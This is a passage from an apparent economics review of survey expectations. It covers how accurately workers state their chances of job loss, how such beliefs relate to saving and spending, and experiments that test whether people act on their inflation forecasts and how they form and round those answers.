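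People who say zero are the exception, because they can't overstate their risk. More than a third of euro area workers gave that answer. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that 2 to 3% of them were out of work three months later, about the same as for everyone who said less than 5%. Among workers who said 5% or more, the average answer was around 20% or higher, and between 5 and 8% were out of work. Workers who give high answers therefore face two or three times the usual risk, but still far less than they state.

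Some of this overstatement comes from how researchers count job losses. Dias da Silva and colleagues record a loss only if the worker is out of work at the next interview, so they miss anyone who lost a job and found another in between. Their data also come mostly from the recovery after the first wave of the pandemic, when governments were paying firms to keep staff on, and a worker could reasonably fear a layoff that the payments then prevented. Penrose and La Cava point out that someone who expects to lose her job may also avoid the loss by finding another job first or working harder to keep the one she has, in which case her answer counts as an error because she acted on it.

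The accuracy of the Dutch answers depends just as much on how job loss is defined. Workers put their chance of losing their job at 17.7% on average, and 21.9% of contracts ended within the year. Excluding cases where the worker got a new contract at the same firm lowers that figure to 18.1%, almost exactly the average answer. But only 3.8% of workers became unemployed with benefits, and the average answer was nearly five times that. Nobody knows which of these events respondents meant, though the 21.9% includes people who left for better work, which "lose your job" describes badly.

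Workers hardly adjust their stated chance of losing their job for the length of the period. In five special rounds during 2020, the European survey asked the same people about the next 3 months and the next 12. Two thirds gave exactly the same answer to both questions, and not only because some said zero twice. The average answers were 11.7% for 3 months and 13.9% for 12, but a worker with a steady 10% chance of losing her job each quarter has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of losing it within a year. Dias da Silva and colleagues interpret the similar answers as a sign that the three-month question is a valid measure. The similarity also suggests that many people report how insecure their job feels and would give much the same number for any period. This would explain why the overstatement looks so large over three months.

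### A stable error in each worker's answers

Because the Australian panel returns to the same workers every year, Penrose and La Cava could test whether a worker who overstates her risk once tends to do it again. They first estimated each worker's actual chance of job loss with a statistical model. It used characteristics such as age, industry and time in the job, and also the worker's own answer, to allow for her private knowledge. They then subtracted this estimate from the answer and split the difference into parts:

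stated chance − estimated chance = worker's usual error + error common to all workers that year + remainder.

Suppose a woman puts her chance of losing her job at 25% every year, while workers like her who give such answers lose their jobs 6% of the time. Her usual error is about 19 points. Most workers had a positive usual error, meaning they overstated their risk year after year, but some persistently understated it. Because some workers gave only a few answers, chance alone would produce part of this spread, but it would not make most workers' errors positive.

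Penrose and La Cava don't claim to know what the trait is. It could be pessimism, little understanding of the economy, or little effort in answering. They found a small sign of pessimism, since workers who overstated their chance of losing a job tended to understate their chance of finding one when unemployed. They also consider people's tendency to overstate small chances and understate large ones, which psychologists have often observed in experiments. That would explain why people overrate a rare event like job loss, but the overstatement should then shrink as the true risk rises, and in their data it grew.

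A stable error of this kind weakens comparisons between people. If one worker says 30% and another says 10%, the difference may reflect their temperaments rather than their jobs. The error matters much less when comparing one worker's answers over time, because a person who always adds 19 points still gives a higher number when her firm is in trouble. Dias da Silva and colleagues found that job loss rose more steeply with the stated chance within the same person than between people. However, their test used only respondents who had moved out of work at least once, a small and unusual group, so it offers only tentative support for the idea.

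When a worker raised her stated chance of job loss by 10 points, she also lowered her forecast of her household's income growth by 0.4 percentage points, which is large next to an average forecast of 1.1%. Dias da Silva and colleagues again compared each worker's answers with her own usual answers, so a permanently gloomy outlook can't explain the link, though a passing mood could.

### The pandemic, and recessions generally

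In 2019 employees had no reason to expect a virus to close their workplaces within months, so their stated chances of losing their jobs could not reflect that risk, however well they knew their firms. In *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, a Bank of Canada paper on American data, Du, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measure how far short such answers fell and distinguish what people could have known from what nobody knew.

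Du and colleagues compare three series. The first is workers' perceived risk of losing their job, taken from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey of about 1,300 household heads. The survey asks about the next 12 months, and they convert the answers to a three-month chance. The second is the rate at which employed people actually became unemployed. The third is a proxy for the risk that a fully informed person would have seen at the time. For each month, an algorithm chose, from about 600 economic indicators and survey series, those that had best predicted job losses over the previous ten years. It then forecast the next three months using only data available at that date.

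The New York survey began in 2013. For earlier years, Du and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate perceived risk from a much older survey, based on how answers in the two surveys moved together after 2013. The first three rows below therefore show estimates of what workers would have said. Each cell gives the chance of losing a job within three months, at the start and at the end of a recession.

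| Recession beginning | Perceived by workers | Forecast by the algorithm | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 3.6% → 4.0% | 3.7% → 4.7% | 4.4% → 4.7% |
| March 2001 | 4.2% → 4.4% | 3.2% → 3.9% | 3.4% → 4.2% |
| December 2007 | 4.2% → 4.7% | 3.3% → 5.4% | 3.4% → 5.1% |
| February 2020 | 3.6% → 4.3% | 3.1% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 16% |

In 2020 the algorithm forecast a job loss rate of 5.5%, slightly closer to the actual 16% than the workers' 4.3%, but both forecasts were too low to be much use to anyone deciding how much to save. The workers' error is therefore little evidence about the quality of lay judgment. It shows that people's knowledge of their own jobs, which is the main reason to ask them, doesn't extend to a shock outside everyone's experience. Within two months of the outbreak, workers' answers and actual job losses were moving together again.

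The recession that began in 2007 is a better test of the workers, because the algorithm predicted most of the rise in job losses. Its forecast rose by nearly two thirds, while the risk workers perceived rose by about an eighth. Over the whole period, when the forecast risk rose by 10%, workers' average answer rose by only about 2%. The response was weakest among the least educated, whose jobs are the most exposed in recessions.

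Du and colleagues suggest that many people update their view of the economy only occasionally. They also note that a recession threatens some jobs much more than others, so workers in safe jobs may rightly leave their answers unchanged, which would hold the average down. The levels in the table are close together, which seems to conflict with the overstatement in the other studies, but Du and colleagues warn that the size and even the direction of such a bias depend on how individual answers are averaged. The changes over time are more reliable than the levels.

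Penrose and La Cava found the opposite pattern in Australia, where workers overstated their risk of job loss by more during the 2001 downturn and again during the global financial crisis. However, the Australian estimate of true risk is based on workers' characteristics and their own answers, not on the hundreds of economic indicators used in the other study, so it may have missed part of the real increase in risk. If it did, some of the apparent exaggeration in those years was justified.

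### Cars, savings and small luxuries

If workers believe the chances they state, the worried ones should prepare. In the Dutch records, people who gave a higher chance of losing their job were about as likely as others to acquire a car in the next 12 months. But the cars they acquired were worth about 2% less for every 10 points of stated chance, although this estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. They were also less likely to buy a new car. The published size of this effect has the same problem as the job-loss figures. Once converted, it implies that about 2.1% of workers who said zero bought a new car within the year, compared with about 1% of those who said 100.

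Car purchases are an awkward test because people don't buy cars only for comfort. Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, note that an unemployed person may not put off buying a car if she needs it to get to job interviews. A worker who fears a layoff may reason similarly and settle for a used car, which would produce the Dutch pattern.

Savings are easier to interpret. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop used bank balances collected by the Dutch authorities, so respondents could not exaggerate their savings. Households saved about €8 more over the year for each additional percentage point in the stated chance of job loss, with income, wealth and family size held equal. Households whose main earner put the chance at 41 to 60% saved about €500 more than households whose main earner put it at 20% or less. The average household saved €418.

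Pettinicchi and Vellekoop call the response modest and point out that Dutch unemployment benefits replace 70 to 75% of earnings. As a rough estimate, someone on the average wage of €40,000 who spends six months on benefits loses about €5,500. If she believes she has a 50% chance of losing her job, and that half of such losses lead to six months without work, her expected loss is about €1,400. Saving an extra €500 would cover part of that loss, but would more than cover it if she privately thinks the chance of losing her job is nearer 10%.

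Americans behaved similarly during and after the Great Recession. Hurd and Rohwedder (2013), in *Expectations and Household Spending*, followed households' monthly spending and could hardly detect any change in the total when the stated chance of unemployment changed. They attribute this to rent, utilities and car payments, which people can't easily cut from one month to the next. But households did reduce spending that was easier to cut. As the stated chance of unemployment went from zero to 100%, they spent 14% less on clothing, 12% less on personal care, and 11% less on eating out and entertainment.

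A worried person would give up these purchases first, but a miserable person might also skip them for no financial reason. A bad month could therefore lower spending and raise the stated chance of job loss at the same time. Saving is less open to this objection. Dias da Silva and colleagues found that workers whose stated chance had risen by 10 points or more reported an increase in savings more often than others.

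### Does it help to see a job loss coming?

Economists have a sharper test of whether people act on their expectations. According to the permanent income hypothesis, the standard model of saving, households base their spending on the income they expect over many years. They should therefore cut back when they learn that they are likely to lose a job. A worker who fully expected the loss should not change her spending when it happens. Spending should fall at that point only to the extent that the loss was unexpected.

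Stephens measured surprise as the stated chance minus the outcome, with job loss counting as 1. A worker who said 90% and lost her job has an error of −0.1, and one who said zero has an error of −1. A worker who said 30% and kept her job has an error of +0.3. He then estimated

change in spending = a + b₁ × positive error + b₂ × negative error + b₃ × job loss,

with other characteristics held equal. The coefficient b₃ captures the fall in spending after a loss that the worker had been certain of. If the standard model is right, b₃ is zero and b₂ is positive, so that the worker who had said zero cuts her spending ten times as much as the one who had said 90%.

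Stephens found little sign of this. After a completely unexpected job loss, yearly food spending fell by up to $1,260 from an average of $6,700, but most of the fall came from the job loss itself rather than the surprise. Penrose and La Cava similarly found that total spending fell by about 9% when workers became unemployed, whether or not they had expected to lose their jobs.

Dias da Silva and colleagues found, as the model predicts, that total spending excluding housing fell by about 6% after a completely unexpected job loss but did not detectably fall after one the worker had fully expected. Workers who had feared a job loss that never came did not increase their spending, perhaps because their jobs were still at risk.

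The European study had more data, with 1,112 job losses in its spending analysis compared with 271 in Stephens's. Its three-month question also gave workers less time to learn something new between answering and losing the job. With a 12-month question, a woman may put her chance of losing her job at 5% in January, hear of layoffs in June and lose the job in October. She then counts as surprised, although she had four months to prepare. Food spending may also be a poor measure, because people can't easily cut it. When Dias da Silva and colleagues ran Stephens's full equation on food alone, they couldn't distinguish the effect of surprise from zero either.

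Even so, their estimate for fully expected losses is imprecise. It is compatible with a fall in spending of up to 3 or 4%, but not with the 9% that Penrose and La Cava found. The two results conflict, perhaps partly because the countries' benefits and job markets differ.

### Why expected losses might still hurt

One explanation is that many households can't prepare. A family that spends everything it earns can't save for a layoff, even one it expects. Penrose and La Cava found some evidence that households short of cash cut their spending more. In the European data, an unexpected job loss also reduced spending more in households whose savings covered less than half a month's income, but the difference from other households could be due to chance.

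Lack of cash can't be the whole explanation, because people fail to prepare even when they know in advance when their income will fall. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used American bank account data to follow people whose unemployment benefits ran out. Their spending dropped sharply when the payments stopped, although the drop in income was large and predictable. Ganong and Noel conclude that even models of rational households with little access to cash don't fit this behavior. If people don't cut back before benefits end, when they have no reason to doubt that they will, then a worker's failure to cut back before an expected layoff is weak evidence that she disbelieved the chance she stated.

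Researchers see a similarly weak response when they don't use stated probabilities. *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, measured the risk of unemployment by occupation and found that it had no large effect on household spending. Some families may plan to wait until they lose a job to adjust. Andersen, Jensen and Johannesen linked customer records from Denmark's largest bank to government registers and found that, in the two years after a job loss, households covered half of the lost income by putting less into savings and other liquid assets, and 30% by cutting spending.

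Random error in the answers would also hide the benefit of foresight. If some workers who said zero had heard rumours, and some who said 50 had no idea, measured surprise is only loosely related to real surprise. The estimate of b₂ then shrinks towards zero, the same attenuation as in the survival studies, and b₃ captures part of the effect of surprise. This would produce results like Stephens's even if every worker acted on her true belief.

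The remaining possibility is that workers don't fully believe the numbers they give, and Stephens discusses other ways to interpret the answers. A woman who says her chance of losing her job is 30% but privately believes it is 5% will prepare for 5%. If she loses her job, the equation counts her as partly forewarned, yet she cuts her spending almost as much as someone who had said zero. This fits with workers overstating the risk in most of the panels and giving similar answers whether the question covers 3 months or 12. It can't be true of everyone, since workers who gave higher chances saved more and cut back on clothes and restaurants.

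Another European result suggests that workers at least partly believe the chances they state. Dias da Silva and colleagues split workers by whether they thought unemployment in their country was higher or lower than the typical respondent did. Among those who thought it was high, a completely unexpected job loss cut total spending by about 11%. Among those who thought it was low, the cut was about 2%, too little to distinguish from zero. A worker who believes jobs are scarce expects a longer time without pay, so she has more to cut if the loss takes her by surprise. Among the workers who thought unemployment was high, those who had given a high chance of losing their job cut back less when they lost it. General gloom doesn't explain that difference, since it could make people cut back after any job loss.

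## Experiments on inflation expectations: paid choices and new information

People forecasting their own survival or job loss can draw on things a researcher doesn't know, such as a recent pain or a rumour at work. They have little private knowledge about inflation, the rate at which prices rise across the economy. They see prices in the shops they use, but statisticians publish the national rate every month, and professional forecasters follow it.

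Everyone surveyed is also forecasting the same inflation rate, so researchers have only one result to check a year later, however many people answer. They therefore mostly compare the average or median answer with that result, and they need many years of answers to learn much.

Inflation is a shared outcome, which makes experiments easier because researchers can offer everyone the same bet on it or tell people a fact that bears on everyone's forecast. Surveys usually ask for a rate, such as 3%, but some also collect stated probabilities by asking for the percent chance that inflation will fall within each of several ranges.

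### Household forecasts since 2021

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey also asks Americans about inflation. The table compares their median forecast for the next 12 months with actual inflation, measured by the consumer price index. The second column gives inflation over the previous year, which is roughly what respondents could have looked up.

| Month of the survey | Inflation over the previous year | Median forecast for the next year | Actual inflation over the next year |
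|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 4.2% | 3.4% or less | 8.3% |
| November 2021 | 6.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| November 2022 | 7.1% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| November 2023 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| November 2024 | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| November 2025 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.7% (year to September 2026) |

Households missed the start of the surge. In April 2021 they forecast inflation of at most 3.4%, and prices then rose by 8.3%. That upper limit comes from investingLive's *New York Fed survey* (2023), which reports that the November 2023 forecast of 3.4% was the lowest since April 2021. By November 2021 households had noticed the surge and raised their forecast from 5.7% to 6.0% in one month. investingLive's *NY Fed* (2021) adds that their uncertainty about the short and medium term was the highest since the survey began.

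Consumers were also slow to see that the inflation surge was ending. In November 2022 they cut their forecast from 5.9% to 5.2%, which Sengezer (2022), in *NY Fed*, calls the biggest one-month decline on record, but inflation fell much further. Their forecasts for the calmer years that followed were close. In November 2024 they expected 3.0%, according to investingLive's *New York Fed survey of consumers* (2024), and prices rose by 2.7%.

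The 3.2% forecast reported in Bloomberg's *US Consumer Inflation Expectations Hold Steady in Fed Survey* (2025) has so far been about half a point too low. Inflation reached 3.7% in September 2026 as energy costs rose sharply (CBS News, *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared*, 2026). Few respondents could have foreseen in November 2025 that a conflict with Iran would begin in February. No 12-month rate exists for October 2026 because the government collected no price data in October 2025 (Cohen, *Consumer sentiment rose to 51.5 in November from 48.0 in October*, 2026).

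On these six dates, the median forecast missed by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the previous year's inflation rate would have given the same average error, while always forecasting 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, would have given an average error of 2.6 points. Six overlapping periods are too few to rank these methods, but the results suggest that households as a group know roughly what inflation has been and can predict little about how it will change.

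Between September and October 2026, euro area consumers raised their median estimate of inflation over the past year from 3.6% to 4.1%, and their forecast for the next year from 3.1% to 3.5%, according to a European Central Bank survey of about 19,000 adults (The Brussels Times, *Euro zone inflation perceptions soar as expectations for income growth plunge*, 2026). Their forecast for five years ahead stayed at 2.5%, so respondents distinguished a temporary rise from a lasting one.

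The level of the answers depends on who asks and how. For October 2026, the New York survey gave a median forecast of 3.9%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026), while the University of Michigan's survey gave 4.7%. RTTNews' *U.S. Consumer Sentiment Improves More Than Previously Estimated November* (2026) reported a Michigan figure of 3.7% for November. Petrol had become much cheaper in the meantime. A past fall in petrol prices doesn't by itself lower inflation over the following 12 months, so some respondents may have expected the recent fall to continue.

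General gloom doesn't explain these movements well. In October 2026 the New York respondents were more inclined to expect rising unemployment than at any time since April 2020 (Derby 2026, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*), but their inflation forecast didn't change.

### A choice between two investments

People could give a reasonable forecast and still ignore it when they spend money, and economists can't easily tell from ordinary purchases whether they do. Someone who expects high inflation has a reason to buy a car before the price rises, but she may also buy early because she is impatient, or late because she has no cash.

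In *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (2015), Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues therefore gave survey respondents a simpler decision with real money at stake. They recruited 771 members of an American internet panel in the summer of 2010 and repeated the survey with 734 of them about five months later. The group was older, richer and better educated than the public.

Respondents first forecast inflation over the next 12 months. A random half were asked about the "rate of inflation" and the rest about the "prices of the things I usually spend money on". Everyone also gave the percent chance that the change would fall in each of ten ranges, from a drop of 12% or more to a rise of 12% or more. After more than 30 other questions, they began the experiment, which they had not been told about beforehand.

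It consisted of ten choices between investment A and investment B, both payable a year later. Investment A paid less the higher inflation turned out to be:

payoff of A = $550 − $50 × inflation rate in percent,

with inflation rounded to the nearest point. The payoff had a maximum of $600, for falling prices, and a minimum of $50, for inflation of 10% or more. Investment B paid a fixed sum, which was $100 in the first question and rose by $50 each time to $550 in the tenth. Half the respondents saw the fixed sums in descending order, which made no detectable difference. After each survey Armantier and colleagues drew two participants and one of the ten questions at random, and a year later they paid those two according to their choices.

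For a respondent who expects inflation of 4%, investment A is worth $350. In the first five questions, B pays between $100 and $300, so she should choose A. In the sixth question, B also pays $350, and either choice is reasonable. From the seventh question on, B pays $400 or more, so she should choose B. If she expected inflation of 8%, A would be worth only $150 to her, and she should switch to B after one or two questions.

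Anyone who understands the choices should switch from A to B at most once. When she switches also depends on her attitude to risk, since only A is a gamble. A cautious person who expects 4% inflation may prefer a guaranteed $300 to a gamble worth $350 on average. If she is very unsure of her forecast, she should switch even earlier.

Making choices that match an expressive answer costs money in this setting. Suppose a woman says 8% because rising prices make her angry, but privately expects 3%. Given her private expectation, investment A is worth $400 to her. If she chooses as though she expected 8%, she takes investment B instead for $200, $250, $300 and $350 in the third to sixth questions, and she loses $50 on average if she is one of the two people drawn for payment.

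Nearly 700 people completed the experiment, so her chance of being drawn was about 0.3%, and keeping up the pretence cost her only about 15 cents on average. Respondents couldn't work this out because they didn't know how many others took part, but they could tell that most people would win nothing. The money alone therefore gives little assurance that people chose according to their private beliefs, so the pattern of their choices matters more.

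Armantier and colleagues considered paying respondents directly for accurate forecasts, using a proper scoring rule, but rejected the idea because such a rule assumes that respondents have no other stake in the outcome, and inflation affects everyone's wealth. Other researchers have paid for accuracy and found that it narrows the gap between the answers that supporters of different parties give about inflation.

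### How closely choices matched forecasts

In the first survey, 87% of respondents with complete answers switched at most once, and in the second, 91% did. This shows only that they understood the task, but when they switched also followed their forecasts. *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2011), an earlier summary of the first survey, reports that the fifty people who chose B every time had forecast inflation of 9.3% on average. At that rate, A is worth about $85, less than the smallest sum B offered, so given their forecast they were right to refuse A every time.

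Respondents who gave higher forecasts switched earlier, even after Armantier and colleagues controlled for age, sex, income, education and risk tolerance. The results were not detectably different when they replaced the single forecast with the average implied by the stated probabilities. For more than 80% of respondents, the forecast lay within the range of averages consistent with their stated probabilities.

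People may have looked up their earlier forecast in the payoff table and chosen accordingly, to appear consistent. If so, nearly everyone would have switched exactly where a person indifferent to risk would, but only 32% did in the first survey and 41% in the second. Among the rest, people who called themselves willing to take financial risks tended to keep choosing A for longer, and those who called themselves cautious tended to switch sooner, as their attitudes to risk would suggest. Armantier and colleagues concede that, because the question about risk came at the end, a respondent could also have adjusted that answer to match her choices, but doing so would take unusual determination.

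The repeated survey is a stricter test because it compares each person's answers over time. Armantier and colleagues studied the 502 people who had switched at most once in both surveys. About three quarters of them changed their forecast by at least half a point. Those who raised it tended to take the fixed sum sooner than before, with a correlation of −0.49 between the two changes. About 20% either moved both answers in conflicting directions or moved one by more than a small amount and left the other alone. But respondents had already seen the experiment by the second survey, so some may have answered the forecast question with the investments in mind.

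Armantier and colleagues also tested whether people changed their choices by the right amount. They assumed that a sum of x dollars is worth x^θ to a respondent, where θ is below 1 for a cautious person and above 1 for a risk-seeking one. They used each person's stated probabilities and choices in the first survey to calculate the values of θ that would explain where she had switched. They then used those values and her new probabilities to predict where she would switch the second time.

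The prediction was exactly right for 41% of the 502 respondents, compared with 16% if they had switched at random. It was right to within one question for 64%. Judging from the width of the predicted ranges, random switching would have achieved that for about a third at most. The 16% is easy to beat because most respondents switched somewhere in the middle of the scale, so even a careless guess would often be close.

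The percentages also exclude anyone whose choices were confused or incomplete in either survey. Of the 734 people who took both surveys, about 28% matched the model exactly, and a little over half changed their choices in a way consistent with their forecasts. For a substantial minority, the forecasts don't explain the choices they made with money a few minutes later.

These people scored lower than the rest on a six-question test of numeracy and financial knowledge, had less education, and took longer over the survey. Someone who got three of the six questions right was 16 percentage points more likely to change her choices inconsistently than someone who got all six. Respondents with no college education were 15 points more likely to do so than those with up to a bachelor's degree, and those with a postgraduate degree were 10 points less likely. Either a poor understanding of the investments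 or forecasts that didn't reflect what respondents believed would produce this pattern.

The confused respondents, who switched back and forth between the investments, forecast inflation of 8.7% on average, compared with 4.8% for those who switched at most once. The fifty people who always chose B apparently believed their high forecasts, but other high forecasts came from people who struggled with numbers, and these raise the average more than the median.

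Even among people who made orderly choices, it matters a good deal whether a researcher reports the average or the median forecast. The average was 4.1% in the first survey and 4.8% in the second, while actual inflation was 3.8% and 2.9%, so the average was nearly right the first time and far too high the second. The median was 3% both times, which was too low the first time and almost exactly right the second.

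Their stated probabilities were equally mixed in accuracy. Actual inflation fell within the middle half of the respondent's own range of likely outcomes for 78% of people in the first survey and 48% in the second. If people judge their uncertainty well, this should happen half the time over many years. The two surveys cover only two years of inflation, however many people answered, and Armantier and colleagues call their evidence on accuracy anecdotal.

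Inflation in the second period rounded to 3%, so investment A would have paid $400. Anyone who had expected 5% and therefore chosen a fixed $350 gave up $50. Their choice was good evidence that they believed their forecast, even though the forecast was wrong.

The experiment drew people's attention to inflation and showed them how each percentage point would change their payoff, which shops and banks don't do. Armantier and colleagues accept that people may disregard inflation in daily life because a possible job loss matters more to them, or because they don't look ahead. They claim only that most people act on their forecasts when given an explicit opportunity.

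### Information experiments

Economists test whether beliefs about inflation affect everyday spending by changing some people's beliefs and not others'. In an information experiment, researchers ask everyone to forecast inflation. They then tell a randomly chosen group a relevant fact, such as the latest inflation rate or the central bank's target, while the control group hears nothing or something irrelevant. They ask everyone to forecast again, and over the following months they find out what both groups bought. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike in income, temperament and everything else, so any later difference in spending beyond what chance would produce must come from the information.

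A simple rule describes how a person might use the fact:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (fact − old forecast).

The weight w is 0 if she ignores the fact and 1 if she adopts it completely. If she expected 8%, hears that professional forecasters expect 3%, and gives their figure a weight of 0.6, she moves to 5%. In Bayesian learning, the standard account of rational updating, w depends on how sure she was to begin with:

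w = variance of her own belief ÷ (variance of her own belief + variance of the error in the fact).

New information about inflation should greatly change the expectations of someone who has only a vague idea of it, but hardly change those of someone who follows the monthly figures.

Armantier and colleagues also tested how people respond to new information, in the same surveys that contained the investment choices. Respondents revised their forecasts in the direction that Bayesian learning predicts, though not always by the predicted amount. Women, older people, and people with lower income, less education or less financial knowledge revised more. They may have been less sure of their first answer, which would justify a larger revision, or more willing to repeat a figure that the survey had just given them.

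By contrast, when HRS interviewers read respondents the official life-table figure, the respondents barely used it in estimating their own survival. One plausible reason is that a woman who knows her family and her health can regard the average lifespan as irrelevant to her own. She can't dismiss the national inflation rate in the same way, because it is the quantity she is forecasting.

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko have done much of this work with co-authors. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), they and Michael Weber gave nearly 20,000 Americans different kinds of information about inflation. People who read the Federal Reserve's full policy statement changed their forecasts about as much, on average, as people who were told only that the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation. A newspaper article about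 the same policy meeting had about half the effect. Many respondents had apparently not known, or not used, a target that the Federal Reserve had announced years earlier.

The book *Expectations Matter* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko 2026) draws on more than a decade of randomized experiments to measure how beliefs influence decisions. It also uses the results to reassess rational expectations, the long-dominant assumption that people use all available information and make no systematic errors.

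### When higher expected inflation lowers spending

Textbook theory predicts that people who expect higher inflation will spend more now. Suppose a family has €20,000 in an account that pays 2% a year and wants to buy a €20,000 kitchen. If the family expects kitchen prices to rise by 5%, it expects the same kitchen to cost €21,000 next year, when it will have only €20,400. The expected return on its savings after inflation is about −3%, so the family should buy now. Central banks have relied on this reasoning when they hoped higher expected inflation would revive a weak economy.

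Economists measure the response by dividing the difference in spending by the difference in beliefs:

effect of one extra point of expected inflation = (spending of informed group − spending of control group) ÷ (forecast of informed group − forecast of control group).

For example, suppose the control group expects 5% inflation and spends €2,000 a month, while the group that heard about low inflation expects 3% and spends €2,050. Dividing the €50 difference in spending by the −2 point difference in expectations gives an effect of −€25 a month for each extra percentage point of expected inflation. The textbook prediction is that spending rises with expected inflation, which would make the effect positive.

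*How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with Dutch households. The information changed people's forecasts, and those whose expected inflation rose as a result sharply cut their spending on durable goods, such as cars and appliances. The textbook effect should have been strongest for these goods, because they are the purchases people can most easily bring forward. The estimates for everyday spending were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

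The Dutch respondents' answers to other questions may explain this. When respondents raised their inflation forecast, they also became more pessimistic about what their own income would buy and about spending in the whole economy. A family that expects its wages to lag behind prices expects to be poorer, so it has a reason to put off buying a new kitchen even if the kitchen will cost more next year.

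Many European consumers seem to think of inflation this way. In the October 2026 survey reported by The Brussels Times, the median respondent expected prices to rise by 3.5% over the next year and income by only 0.6%. Between September and October, expected inflation rose while expected income growth fell from 1.1% to 0.6%.

The Dutch households appear to have acted on what they believed, but a researcher who looked only for the textbook response would have concluded that their forecasts were meaningless or that they had misunderstood the question. Behavior can therefore be a misleading test of a belief when the researcher doesn't know the respondent's other beliefs.

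The experiment also shows the direction of cause, which the earlier comparisons of job-loss fears with spending on clothes and restaurants could not. A random draw decided which Dutch households heard the news about inflation, so low spirits can't have caused both the higher forecasts and the lower spending.

But the information may have changed more than the inflation forecast. Someone who learns that prices are rising fast may also become anxious or trust the government less, and cut her spending for those reasons, yet the division above attributes the whole difference in spending to expected inflation. The Dutch respondents also changed their views of income and the economy. The experiment therefore shows that news about inflation lowered their spending on durables, but it is less informative about the effect of a change in the inflation forecast alone.

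These experiments also cannot establish that a respondent had any expectation before the interview. Suppose a man has never thought about inflation. He makes up 5% when the interviewer asks, hears that the rate is 2%, settles on 3%, and buys a car the next month. The researchers would correctly record that his new belief affected his spending, even though his first answer did not reflect anything he believed before the interview. The investment experiment has the same limitation, because a person can form a forecast on the spot and sincerely act on it half an hour later.

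The size of the revision gives some evidence of whether respondents believed their first answer. Those who made it up have no reason to keep any of it, so their weight on the new fact should be close to 1. Those who move only part of the way may be weighing the fact against an earlier belief, but they may also distrust the survey or not want to contradict what they said a few minutes before.

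## Studies of how people arrive at a number

In survey data, an inflation forecast of 4% that a respondent has just made up looks the same as one she has held for months. Researchers tell such answers apart partly by asking people where the number came from, and partly by changing details of the question that shouldn't matter.

### Round numbers

Answers to percent-chance questions cluster at round numbers, especially 0, 50 and 100, a pattern called heaping. Much of this is ordinary rounding, but some people answer 50 because they have no idea what the probability is.

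These vague 50s distort averages most when the event is rare. They might explain why men put their risk of burglary at 16% on average when only 5% had been burgled the year before. If three quarters of the men said 5% and the rest said 50% because they had no idea, the average would be about 16%, even though nobody exaggerated the danger. The median would still be 5%. This example doesn't show that the men answered this way, but it is a reason to check the median before concluding that people are fearful.

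Rounding is easier to correct for, because people do it consistently. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, examined HRS answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that each person rounded in much the same way from one survey to the next. About half of respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so they might distinguish 2 from 5 but not 42 from 45. Only about 5% did the reverse. People also used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in 5, perhaps because they think in quarters.

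Giustinelli and colleagues use these habits to replace each answer with a range of possible beliefs. They infer how coarsely a person rounds in each part of the scale from her answers on one subject, such as health. For example, if all of a woman's answers about her health are multiples of 10, they treat her 30 as anything from 25 to 35. If she answers only 0, 50 or 100, they treat her 50 as anything from 25 to 75.

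On this reading, someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will say zero for any belief below 5%, so an answer of zero doesn't always mean that the respondent thinks the event is impossible. This may be why European workers who put their chance of losing their jobs at zero were out of work three months later about as often as those who had said 1 to 4%.

The method assumes that the respondent had a belief to round. If someone says 50 because they have no idea, only the full range from 0 to 100 describes what they think. Someone with no better answer might also say 30, which would look just like a rounded estimate.

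### Recalled and new expectations

In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) ask people to forecast, for example, the return on the American stock market over the next 12 months. They then ask whether each respondent already had a "pretty precise" expectation before the survey, had a rough one, or formed one only during the survey. They count both precise and rough expectations as previously formed, meaning that the respondent formed the expectation earlier and can recall it.

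People may misremember, or claim an opinion to look informed, so Andre and colleagues tested the question about earlier expectations on 304 Americans. They asked about matters on which nearly everyone should have a view, such as whether their own life will end, and matters on which hardly anyone should, such as who will win the Malaysian Super League. People reported an earlier expectation in 97% of cases for the familiar matters and 8% for the obscure ones. Rewording the question changed the answers little.

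In an experiment with 1,980 Americans, Andre and colleagues asked one group to answer questions about inflation and spend five minutes reading about it online. Other groups did the same for the stock market or population growth. A day later, everyone took a seemingly unrelated survey. Among people who had read about population growth, 58% said they already had an expectation of inflation before the survey. The share was 22.5 percentage points higher among people who had read about inflation. For stock returns, the difference was 24.8 points. People who had prepared also answered 18 to 26% faster, as would be expected if they were remembering a number rather than working one out.

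The experiment supports the measure, but it also shows how shallow a previously formed expectation can be. Some of the expectations were a day old, and a survey had prompted them. The HRS and other panels ask the same people the same questions for years, so some respondents may recall a number they first thought of in an earlier interview.

In the main survey, in July 2025, Andre and colleagues asked each of 3,017 Americans ten questions drawn at random from a list of thirty. On average, people reported an earlier expectation 54% of the time.

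| Domain | Share with a previously formed expectation |
|---|---|
| National economy | Inflation 60%, unemployment 51%, recession about 50%, economic growth 35%, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate 30% |
| Investments and borrowing | Return on their own stocks (stockholders only) 71%; stock market return, price of their home, and interest on savings or credit cards 41 to 45% |
| Work and income | Time of retirement 79%, household income 70%, becoming unemployed 65%, finding a job 62% |
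| Health (under 65 only) | Dying, or becoming unable to work, before 65: about 50% |
| Society | Whether climate change is happening 90%, the gender pay gap 73%, income inequality 46% |
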